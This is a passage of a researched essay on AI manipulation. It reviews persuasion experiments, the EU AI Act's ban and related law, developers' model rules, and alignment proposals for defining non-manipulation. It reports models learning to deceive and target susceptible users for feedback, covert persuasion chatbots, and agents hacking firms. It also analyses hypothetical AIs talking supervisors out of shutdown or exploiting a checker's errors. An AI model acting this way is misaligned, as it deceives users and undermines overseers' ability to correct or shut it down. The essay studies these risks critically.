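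The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by replacing half of a system's claims with true but irrelevant ones. If people were persuaded just as much, they would probably be using the number of claims as a cue.

There is some evidence that people didn't assess the claims very well. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). False claims were as strongly linked as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. But opinions formed without much thought tend to fade quickly, and the AI's effect shrank proportionally no more than the human persuaders' effect did. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

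It can be rational to believe a claim you can't check, as patients often do when they accept survival figures from their doctors. But the quality of the patient's decision then depends on the speaker's honesty, and a system that argues for one side may leave out facts that favour the other. An adviser that recited 37 true facts in favour of surgery would do well on a test that counted evidence, but the patient might still never think about the early deaths.

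So a test based on reasons and evidence has to check more than whether they are present. Fact-checkers can measure whether the claims are true, as they did here, and could also check what a system left out. To test separately whether listeners can use the claims, researchers could ask them afterwards to explain the best argument on the other side, or to say which claim would change their minds if it turned out to be false. The persuasion experiments mostly recorded people's opinions before and after the conversation, and their own impressions of it.

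### Signing without being convinced

A hospital that rewards its adviser for collecting signatures cares about what patients do, and what patients believe may not predict that well. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI systems ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The systems and strategies that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures.

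Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Commitment escalation, which resembles leading a patient from a scan to a date for surgery, raised signing by 20.6 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7. These differences are modest, so any link between opinions and signatures is hard to detect. The finding is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments.

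The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Some may have needed only a reminder to do what they wanted anyway, and on an endorsement account there is nothing wrong with that. Others may have signed to end an awkward conversation. The petition records don't show who belongs to which group, just as a signed consent form doesn't show whether a patient authorized an operation or merely went along with it.

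### Influence that people don't notice

Most of these experiments put people in a conversation meant to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested influence meant to go unnoticed. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use in daily life. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against their user's views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Other participants had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

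Much of the tenfold gap between open and hidden influence comes from how rarely the stealth chatbot found a chance to raise the topic and how little it then said, so the gap doesn't show that hidden influence is ten times weaker. Four in ten people in the stealth group never saw the topic mentioned, and those who did usually saw a few sentences. Earlier in the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar covert instructions, and opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations.

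The study measures influence with a concealed aim well, which matters on the view that manipulation is hidden influence. The concealment was imperfect, since people in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. The researchers also did not assess whether the arguments were good, so a chatbot that quietly mentioned sound evidence about basic income would have received the same score as one that quietly misled people, if both had moved opinions equally.

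### How near is a deliberative poll to reflection?

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, judge AI influence by comparing it with what people come to think after careful discussion. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Organisers record the citizens' opinions before and after. Hewitt and colleagues used the results of four such American polls, which covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 other Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Most of these participants discussed the same proposals, and the rest discussed travel.

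Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations about them. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so the content of the conversations seems to have mattered. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring what people would endorse on reflection, because the polls roughly approximate Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions.

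The study's main limitation is that it compares averages for different groups of people. Suppose deliberation would raise everyone's support for a proposal by half a point. If AI conversations raised half the participants' support by two points and lowered the other half's by one, the average change would be the same, but each participant would end up 1.5 points away from where deliberation would have taken them. There are signs of a difference like this. In the polls, opinions moved closer together and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank. After the AI conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the travel group, and the partisan gap did not shrink.

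The comparison also measures the direction of opinion change but not its size, so an AI that pushed people the right way but much too far could still do well. Nor does it measure methods, so a system that frightened people into the opinions they would have reached by deliberating would get a good score. Such influence might be acceptable under an endorsement account but would not be under a process account. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that matching results don't imply matching mechanisms, and that an AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll would.

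The models in this experiment were discussion partners with no instructions to push a view, so we don't yet know whether the benchmark would detect a model that pushed one. Researchers could test this by adding a deliberately manipulative model. They could also better approximate individual reflection by having people take part in a deliberative poll after talking to the AI, then checking who kept their new opinions.

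### What users approve of

Asking users whether they approve of an AI's influence is much cheaper than organising a deliberative poll. The philosophical objection to relying on their answers is that successful manipulation can produce approval, and there is now evidence that this happens.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users whenever that earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, models could learn to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Someone who read a random sample of such a model's conversations might therefore see nothing wrong. Because language models played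 the users, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation and deception, but not how often real people would reward them.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has studied real users. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated classifiers to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead someone to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that weren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had actually adopted such value judgements or taken such actions, which suggests that some of them came to regret it. But users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs kept giving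 good ratings, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

This study covers more of what a definition of manipulation needs than a count of cues does, because it examines the person's beliefs, values and actions. But it infers all of them from the transcript, and a classifier can't check what someone would have valued without the conversation. The ratings also come only from people who chose to give them.

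Participants' ratings in the controlled experiments were a similarly poor guide to manipulation. In the DeepMind policy conversations, people rated the AI equally helpful (4.2 out of 5) whether or not it had instructions to use manipulative cues, but slightly less balanced when it had them (3.5 compared with 3.7). In the comparison with deliberative polls, participants liked some models much better than others, but the models had about the same effect on their opinions. Users of the stealth chatbot trusted it as much as other participants trusted theirs, but were a little less willing to recommend it. So users' answers may help to detect manipulation, especially when the question is specific, but ratings of overall satisfaction are of very little use.

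### Scores that change with the task

Experiments with people are slow, so developers also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests that need no human participants. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In one setting, a model negotiated how to split some tokens. In another, it answered a buyer's questions about a product that might be defective, and in a third, it sorted someone's email under secret instructions to bury certain messages.

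The researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of the first five settings and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order in two settings, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. The average correlation between settings was 0.055. For example, the model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when selling a product. With only six models, the correlation between any two settings is very imprecise, but the results as a whole don't support the idea that some models are generally more manipulative than others.

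This may be partly because the settings measured manipulation differently. In the negotiation, manipulation meant overstating a private valuation by more than 10%. In the debate, it meant moving a panel of AI jurors at least ten points towards a false claim, so the score depended on the jurors' responses as well as what the model said. In the sales task, it was the share of answers that were misleading or false.

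What made models manipulate also varied by task. Penalties for lying had the largest effect in the negotiation, while whether the product was defective mattered most in the sales task. A hospital would therefore learn little about its adviser from a good score in a negotiation game. It would learn more by testing the adviser on consent conversations, including ones where an honest answer is likely to lead the patient not to sign.

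## How do laws and AI developers' rules draw the line?

A hospital in the European Union can't choose its own definition of manipulation for its AI adviser. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, and data protection law sets conditions for some kinds of consent that a hospital may ask patients for. AI developers also publish rules for their own models. People need to be able to apply all of these rules without first settling what manipulation is.

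### The EU's ban, clause by clause

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act forbids anyone to market or use an AI system that meets three conditions. First, it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Second, it has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided. Third, this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains each clause in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. It adds in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

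The first draft of the ban covered only subliminal techniques. Amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The usual example of a subliminal technique is an image that flashes by too quickly for anyone to notice. The Commission also includes influence when the person is unaware of how it works or what effect it has, such as drawing attention to some content so that people miss the rest. Franklin and colleagues had recommended a similar reading while the Act was still a draft. On the Commission's reading, the survival frame might count as subliminal.

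Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. A person may notice such a technique and still be unable to resist it, so open nagging could qualify. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission does not require that anyone planned the manipulation. A system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they get better human feedback, and the ban may then apply regardless of what its maker intended. The ban does not cover manipulative behaviour that is merely incidental, provided the maker has taken precautions against any likely significant harm.

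Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission is lenient about chatbots that occasionally make things up if the company has warned users and built in safeguards, but not in sensitive settings such as health, where serious harm is likely. It also suggests taking guidance from EU consumer law, under which even accurate information may be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

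A technique can fall under the ban because of either its objective or its effect. The Commission imagines a well-being chatbot that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water. The ban covers it even if the company only wanted to keep people healthy. It can apply before anyone has had a heart attack, but an authority needs good grounds for thinking that the technique is likely to have such effects.

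The "informed decision" clause comes closest to a process account of manipulation, because it concerns the effect on a person's ability to decide. For the Commission, an informed decision requires her to understand the relevant information, including her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour. The last requirement is unusual, since surgeons, for example, aren't expected to explain how their phrasing might sway a patient.

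Franklin and colleagues had proposed that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement would have made the ban circular, because manipulation would be defined by its impairment of informed decisions, which would themselves be defined partly by the absence of manipulation. The Commission's version avoids this circularity, but someone still has to decide which information is relevant.

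To decide whose ability counts, authorities should normally consider the average member of the group that the system affects, but they may look at particular people if the system tailors its messages. In consumer law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, though the Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that such a person can still have cognitive biases. In the lung cancer experiment, the change of wording altered the choices of at least 26 people in 100. Perhaps most people would have chosen the same treatment either way, but the Commission points out that the consumer test isn't statistical, so an authority could still reasonably conclude that the average patient is vulnerable to the change of wording.

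The ban requires **significant harm**, which can be physical, psychological or financial. Its severity, scale and reversibility all matter, as does the vulnerability of the people affected. This requirement leaves much manipulation outside the ban. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which is not banned because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. An adviser that terrified a patient into an operation that prolonged her life might fall outside the ban for the same reason.

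### What the Commission counts as persuasion

The Act doesn't forbid lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as transparent and respectful of autonomy. Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. The system should also explain its objectives, give accurate information and help the person evaluate it.

The Commission pairs examples of persuasion with examples of manipulation. In one pair, a system that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge, to give them better support, is persuading them, while one that secretly detects their emotions to offer a higher price when they are most likely to buy is manipulating them. These cases are easy because the manipulative system is both secretive and harmful to the customer. A language course that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster is harder to classify, because it can involve secrecy without harm.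 The Commission says the course isn't manipulative if the system is open about the techniques and users freely consent. That seems right, but it means that a technique on the Act's list can be acceptable, depending on whether the consent is valid.

The requirement to explain the system's objectives could matter more than the examples. If an adviser made a sound case for surgery only because the hospital rewards it for signatures, this requirement would mean that it had to tell the patient about the reward.

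There is also an exception for lawful medical treatment. Therapists may, for example, use subliminal techniques to treat a mental illness if they follow medical standards and get the patient's explicit consent. An adviser that manipulates patients into consenting can't rely on this exception, because it requires consent and the manipulation puts that consent in doubt.

### Enforcement and amendments up to late 2026

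Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others, so a hospital that bought its AI adviser from a small firm would probably deal with a national authority.

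Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes new bans on using AI to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and mentions no change to the clause on manipulation. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The Commission had explained in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that the manipulation clause didn't cover such images because the systems that make them, however harmful, don't manipulate the victims into doing anything.

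In the same report, the Commission found that most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, partly because they had so little experience of applying it. They are beginning to gain that experience. In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* on a more prominent investigation that has little to do with persuasion. The AI Office is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, and lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Companies still have to rely mostly on the Commission's examples to interpret the manipulation clause.

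### Consent to the use of data

Suppose the hospital also asks the patient for permission to train its adviser on her conversations. National medical law governs her consent to surgery, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs her consent to this use of her data. The GDPR requires that consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

| Condition | What it requires here | What it concerns |
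|---|---|---|
| Freely given | She can refuse or withdraw without losing out, and her treatment doesn't depend on agreeing | Her options, and pressure on her |
| Specific | The hospital asks about training the adviser separately from other purposes | The form of the request |
| Informed | The hospital tells her at least who will use the data and why, in plain language | What she is told, and indirectly what she understands |
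| Unambiguous | She makes a statement or takes a clear action; silence or a box ticked in advance is not enough | The form of her answer |

None of these conditions requires anyone to find out how she weighed the request. "Informed" comes closest, but in practice the hospital meets it mainly by telling her the right things clearly. The GDPR also requires the hospital to be able to prove that she consented, which favours conditions that leave a record. Faden and Beauchamp call this the institutional sense of informed consent.

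Rules about form can still protect her reasoning. People tend to leave a pre-ticked box as it is, and banning such boxes removes that influence without anyone having to measure it. The GDPR also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, which limits what the hospital gains from catching her at a weak moment. These rules protect her less against a guilt trip. If the adviser tells her that other patients will die unless people like her share their data, the request may still be specific and her answer unambiguous. A regulator could argue that her consent wasn't freely given, but would then have to decide how much guilt is too much. The Commission cites guidance from data protection authorities that information for the public should avoid manipulative language, but applying that guidance still requires deciding what counts as manipulative.

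The EU was still negotiating wider changes to the GDPR in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case.

### What AI developers write for their own models

Developers revise their rules often. The wording discussed here dates from January 2026 for Anthropic and from 2025 for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. The constitution tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their "rational agency", and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It treats false impressions created by selective framing as deception. As a check, Anthropic suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. These passages concern the method and the person's reasoning, and they apply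 whether or not anyone is harmed. A separate passage, on what businesses may have Claude do to their users, also depends on harm, because it rules out manipulating users against their interests, for example with false urgency or threats.

In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. The rule mainly concerns aims and methods, and OpenAI justifies it by people's right to make their own informed decisions. An adviser that gives only the survival figures uses at least one of the listed methods, but the agenda might be the hospital's. In that case, whether the adviser may pursue it depends on the parts of the Model Spec about what businesses can instruct a model to do.

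Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework identifies capabilities so dangerous that the company should take extra precautions before releasing a model. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Focusing on the size of the effect and the harm makes sense for deciding which models need closer attention, because a model that can change millions of minds is dangerous if misused, even if it mostly uses good arguments. But the threshold doesn't help judge a single conversation. One hospital's AI adviser could mislead every patient it spoke to without coming near the threshold.

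### A right not to be manipulated

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation. In his book *Manipulation* (2025), he doubts that a single definition can cover everything people call manipulative, and offers two quite different accounts. He also treats what counts as manipulation as a separate question from whether it is wrong.

Sunstein tests definitions of manipulation on cases such as a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" but adds $90 in unavoidable fees, and a father who tries to get his adult child to visit by bringing up his age and all he sacrificed. It would be odd for a court to hear a complaint about the father. The hotel is a much better target for the law because its guests lose money they never agreed to spend. Sunstein writes that liars and deceivers are often thieves, who take people's money, time or votes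 without their consent. In an earlier article, *Manipulation as Theft* (2022), he extended the comparison to some manipulators. He also warned that a general legal right not to be manipulated could be too vague and broad, and suggested that lawmakers start by banning particular practices.

This explains how an approximate definition could be good enough. Lawmakers would use it to find practices worth banning, then write precise bans. A hotel can follow a rule to advertise its full price without knowing whether hiding the fees was deception, manipulation or both.

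The approach works best where people agree about which facts matter, as they do about the full price of a room or the risk of dying in surgery. A hospital can follow a rule that requires it to give both sets of survival figures, and an inspector can check that it did. But someone who wants to get around precise rules can usually find a tactic the rules don't cover. *Regulating AI* (Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates three subliminal and five manipulative techniques to help people recognise manipulation under the Act, but an AI system that learns by trial and error could easily find another.

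A general ban covers new tactics, but it leaves the difficult decisions to whoever applies it. They must decide what "appreciably", "relevant", "average" and "significant" mean in each case, and two inspectors who agree on every fact could still reach different verdicts. Much of the law works this way. Courts decide what counts as reasonable care without a complete theory of carelessness, and their decisions gradually make the standard clearer. But that requires a stream of decisions, which the AI Act doesn't yet have. This approach also suits developers' rules badly, because the model itself has to apply them in the middle of a conversation, usually with no one to hear an appeal.

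Rough rules seem to be enough for tactics that nearly everyone would condemn once someone pointed them out. They don't settle how much fear, guilt or emphasis is acceptable, and a general clause only postpones that question until someone complains.

### The adviser under two of the rules

Suppose the adviser gives the patient only the survival figures because it wants her to choose surgery, and she does. The adviser has fairly clearly broken the rule in Anthropic's constitution, even if surgery was the better choice for her. Its selective framing exploits a known bias, and it would presumably be reluctant to explain why it left out the deaths.

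The technique probably meets the AI Act's criteria, and the objective certainly does. It is less certain that the frame appreciably impaired her ability to decide, because she could have worked out the deaths by subtraction. Significant harm is even harder to establish, because surgery is riskier at first but has better survival after five years. An authority could find significant harm if it cared most about early deaths, but might find a benefit if it cared most about the later years. Whether the Act prohibits the framing would then depend on how the authority weighed the next year against the next five, a choice that was the patient's to make.

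Suppose the adviser has spent months changing the patient's priorities with true stories, then shows her all the figures and asks once. Franklin and colleagues worried about cases like this. They argued that because the Act refers to behaviour, a system might escape the ban if it altered people's preferences long before any harmful behaviour followed. They wanted the ban to mention preferences, but the final text still refers only to behaviour. The Commission's definition of an informed decision could still bring the adviser under the ban, because the patient knows everything about the treatments but doesn't know what the adviser has done to her priorities. Asking Anthropic's question about disclosure would reveal the same omission. Neither objection would apply if the adviser had announced its aim at the start.

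## Can an AI system be given the goal of not manipulating people?

Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models in plain language not to manipulate people. Such a rule works as long as a model applies the words roughly as its developers would, including in situations the developers never considered. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, worry most about systems that can search through a vast number of ways to reach a goal. Some hoped to avoid defining manipulation by giving these systems a simpler goal, such as obeying instructions. Steven Byrnes reviews these attempts in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) and concludes that the simpler goals also require the concept of manipulation.

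### Goals that a system can meet by changing the person

Suppose the hospital scores its adviser by how often it carries out a doctor's instructions. If she tells it to make sure every patient understands both treatments, it might succeed 60% of the time. If she tells it to send every patient a leaflet, it will succeed 99% of the time. The adviser can therefore raise its score by persuading her that a leaflet is enough. In *User maximization*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) warns against this kind of scoring. If a system can affect the user's instructions, maximising its success at following them includes getting the user to give easier ones. The hospital could score the adviser only on the doctor's original instructions, but then the adviser would gain nothing by following her new ones if she changed her mind.

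The problem extends beyond obedience. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that any system whose goal involves dealing with people has an incentive by default to change them in whatever way helps it achieve that goal. For example, Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender system may gain from making its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged.

An AI system told to help someone get what she wants, and to act only with her consent, could make its task easier by getting her to want less or by changing what she would consent to. Jacob Cannell proposed in 2022 that AI systems should maximise people's empowerment, roughly their power to bring about whatever they might want. In reply to Byrnes, he accepts that manipulating people could sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term potential, and says parents face the same trade-off with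 their children.

Another proposal is corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Definitions of corrigibility usually mention manipulation explicitly. As the alignment researcher Max Harms points out, a 2015 paper on corrigibility required that a system not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, although most goals would give it a reason to. Potham (2025) describes a corrigible model as one that accepts shutdown "without resistance, deception, or manipulation".

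Byrnes imagines a supervisor who wants to shut down an AI system. The system could disable the shutdown button, or it could talk her out of pressing it. In the second case, the button still works and the system hasn't disobeyed anyone. Suppose she wants to shut it down because of a report that it gave patients the wrong doses. If the report is mistaken and the system shows her the error, she has a good reason to change her mind. If the report is correct and the system dwells on how much its patients will miss it, it has probably manipulated her. A rule that the system must stop when she presses the button allows both conversations. A rule against arguing with her would prevent the manipulation, but it would also keep the system from telling her about the error.

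### A boundary that depends on what people care about

Yudkowsky calls a concept value-laden if a system can't reliably apply it without knowing a lot about what people care about. *Value-laden* gives the example of asking an AI to cure cancer without important side effects. If the cure raises the level of a thyroid hormone by 5%, that probably isn't an important side effect. If it raises serotonin by 5% and this changes the patient's emotional life, that is. A system could predict both changes perfectly and still not know which one matters. In *Humean degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) says more generally that what counts as an "important impact" depends on the preferences of whoever is asking.

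To apply a definition of manipulation, a system has to know which omissions matter and how much appeal to guilt is too much. This is why manipulation looks value-laden and why definitions of it seem to need a standard of good deliberation. Examples help, but they may not cover the next case. *Value-laden* gives a hypothetical example in which programmers teach a system to recognise people but never show it a frozen brain that someone hopes to revive. By most simple measures the brain is more like a rock than a person, but people who want to avoid killing anyone would want the system to be careful with it. Similarly, an adviser trained on conversations about surgery might talk to a patient who wants to stop dialysis, where considerations absent from its training could matter most.

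Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they probably acquire concepts such as honesty early in training. This makes it more likely that these concepts will shape their motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that natural selection, by contrast, couldn't aim human motives directly at genetic fitness, because our ancestors had no such concept. Still, an AI system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

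Even a system that aims not to manipulate people may be slightly wrong about what counts as manipulation, and strong optimisation makes small errors matter more. Suppose the adviser can choose from 1,000 messages, of which 100 are manipulative. A checker passes all the honest messages and catches 99 of the manipulative ones. If the adviser picks at random from the 901 messages that pass, it will manipulate a patient about once in 900 conversations. But if the remaining manipulative message gets the most signatures and the adviser chooses messages on that basis, it will manipulate every patient.

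Arbital's *AI alignment*, an index of concepts in the field, describes Goodhart's Curse, in which optimising an imperfect measure of what we value selects for the measure's errors. It also warns of the "nearest unblocked strategy", the closest alternative a system can find when someone forbids its first choice. Philosophical definitions of manipulation seem vulnerable to both. D'Ambrosio, in *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, thinks the literature contains perhaps 20 such definitions, and that several closely related concepts agree about ordinary cases but differ on unusual ones. Philosophers can tolerate these differences, but a system searching for the most effective permissible message has an incentive to explore the unusual cases. The danger depends on how hard the system searches, and one that imitates what a good doctor would normally say will come across such cases much less often.

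### Staying close to what she would have wanted anyway

Byrnes wants what the researcher John Wentworth calls a "True Name", a precise definition that still captures the intended idea under strong optimisation. He is particularly interested in hypothetical AI systems with motives loosely modelled on human ones. He considers several possible definitions of manipulation, or substitutes for a definition.

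In 2024 Harms suggested comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the system had done nothing. He combined this with a measure of power, so that a system does well if it gives people more power without changing their values. In simplified form, the score is:

*score* = (*power with the system* − *power without it*) × *similarity of values*

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. Power is how much better a person does, by her own values, when she acts on them than when she acts on values drawn at random. Suppose half of patients care most about the coming year and half about the next five. A treatment is worth 1 to a patient if it suits her priorities and 0 if it doesn't. Someone acting on random priorities would choose a suitable treatment half the time, so power is the chance of choosing a suitable treatment minus 0.5. Without the adviser, patients choose a suitable treatment 75%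 of the time.

| What the adviser does | Suitable choices | Power | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains all the figures | 100% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Uses a frame so strong that everyone chooses surgery | 50% | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Tells stories until 90% care most about the next five years, then explains all the figures | 100% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

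The similarity of 0.69 comes from a formula that Harms suggests as an example, *e* raised to the power of minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The score penalises the frame because patients' choices no longer depend on their priorities, and it penalises the stories because they changed those priorities. Few of the other accounts can explain what is wrong with both. But the storytelling adviser scores higher than one that says nothing, because more power can offset the penalty for changed values.

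Byrnes objects that even plain true information can change what a person wants. Harms replies that the comparison applies only to terminal values, the things a person cares about for their own sake. So it is fine to change someone's plan to visit a shop by telling him it is closed, but not to change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes concedes that his objection might be overstated, but doubts that he could build such an abstract distinction into the motives of the systems he studies.

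Harms's reply answers the objection about survival figures, but the comparison still treats welcome changes in values as harmful. Harms admits that the comparison would discourage a system from discussing the history of philosophy. It would also penalize an adviser for protecting the patient from an advertiser who would otherwise have changed her priorities. Harms thinks that comparing values over a very short period would reduce this problem. He has since discarded the formula because of an error in how it measured power. A very capable system could exploit that error to score well while making the world terrible by most people's values.

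### Following her reflection

A system could instead aim to move a person towards the conclusions she would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. But reflection may not lead to a single result, and Byrnes also asks whether such a system would accept correction now. If it were confident that its supervisor would eventually decide to keep it running, it might use whatever method worked to talk her out of shutting it down. He also has no idea how to train a system to pursue such an abstract goal.

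A commenter on Byrnes's essay outlines a more elaborate version from the Alignment Research Center. The system models the person's future self after every action it might take, and takes an action only if these future selves collectively approve of it. This partly addresses the problem that successful manipulation produces approval. The patient who heard months of stories would approve of them, but the versions of her who heard other stories, or none, might not.

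Someone still has to decide how much each version of the patient counts. Suppose one powerful story would move her priorities a full step towards the next five years, and no story would move them back. If the versions of her who eventually hear the story count as much as those who never do, the process would probably move her priorities half a step. Other weights would move them more or less, and her present values don't determine which weights are right.

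### Not caring what she ends up wanting

In another approach, the system gives people relevant information but doesn't optimise for any particular effect on what they want. The adviser would explain surgery and radiation without choosing its words to favour either. Byrnes thinks this matches our intuitions well. In theory, it also deals with the shutdown case, since a system indifferent to the supervisor's decision would have no reason to talk her out of shutting it down.

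Byrnes objects that a system can't explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands it. He hopes that AI systems will discover important truths about AI safety and explain them to people. To do that, he wants a system something like a disagreeable nerd, who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation. Such a system aims to influence people's beliefs, and what people believe affects what they want.

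One commenter suggests that the system could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, but not for them to accept the conclusion. This distinction is useful for the adviser, because someone can understand the survival figures and still choose either treatment. It is less useful when properly understanding an argument would mean accepting it. Armstrong argued that rewarding understanding also gives the system a state of mind to aim for in people.

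Another commenter proposes checking whether the outcome depends on the person. A system designed to convince people to want pink ponies will get the same answer from someone who loves horses and someone who hates them, while good advice leads different people to different choices. A hospital could test its AI adviser on patients with different priorities. If nearly all of them chose surgery, the adviser would be suspect. The test works less well for facts, since patients should all learn the same survival figures whatever their priorities.

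*On The Formal Definition of Alignment* suggests that a person and an AI discussing values should be about equally likely to change each other's minds. This would limit one-sided persuasion, but the two could still manipulate each other equally. The proposal also uses the word "manipulative" to identify which changes of values are unwelcome, but doesn't define it.

### Limiting impact, or copying human judgement

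Changing what a person wants tends to have large effects on the world, so a system that avoided large effects might avoid manipulation. *Value-laden* explains that this could be easier than forbidding only bad effects, because a boundary around every effect may be much simpler to describe than one around just the effects people care about, just as a library of all possible books contains less information than a library with one book. The system could keep its total impact small and ask people about any effects that remained.

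Byrnes answers that good advice can have as large an impact as manipulation. A patient who learns the five-year figures may choose a different treatment and live a very different life. Armstrong adds, in *How much can value learning be disentangled*, that even low impact depends on values, because for any action a system takes, one can invent a goal that makes it the worst possible action. A commenter on Armstrong's post replies that we don't need to satisfy every imaginable goal, only a broad range of ordinary ones. That seems right, but it only helps us measure impact, which doesn't distinguish a doctor who tells a patient the figures from one who hides them.

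The last candidate is to have the system learn which influences people consider good or bad, and avoid the bad ones. Byrnes calls this giving up on a precise definition. He expects the idea to seem obvious to people who work on language models, but doesn't say whether it would work for those models. He worries that, in the systems he studies, a goal such as making people happy would lead the system to gradually shift the judgements about which influences are good or bad until they allowed whatever best served that goal.

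One commenter proposes instructing the system to avoid anything its user would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases. For example, a system that likes pink ponies and plans to emphasise how wonderful they are would have to tell the user, who could then object. Another commenter replies that a system with a strong enough preference for ponies could steer the user away from asking, or arrange for someone less suspicious to be in charge. Reporting protects people only from a system that already puts following instructions ahead of its other goals.

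The researcher Abram Demski prefers to ask whether a change of mind is legitimate. People usually trust their later opinions, because they expect to have learned something, but they don't trust opinions they would form while drunk. Many people refuse heroin for the same reason, even though they know they would enjoy it and want more. Demski suggests training a fast AI to predict what people would conclude by a slower process that they trust. Byrnes thinks "legitimate" is probably a better word than "not manipulative", but no more precise.

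### Does the concept rest on a mistake about free will?

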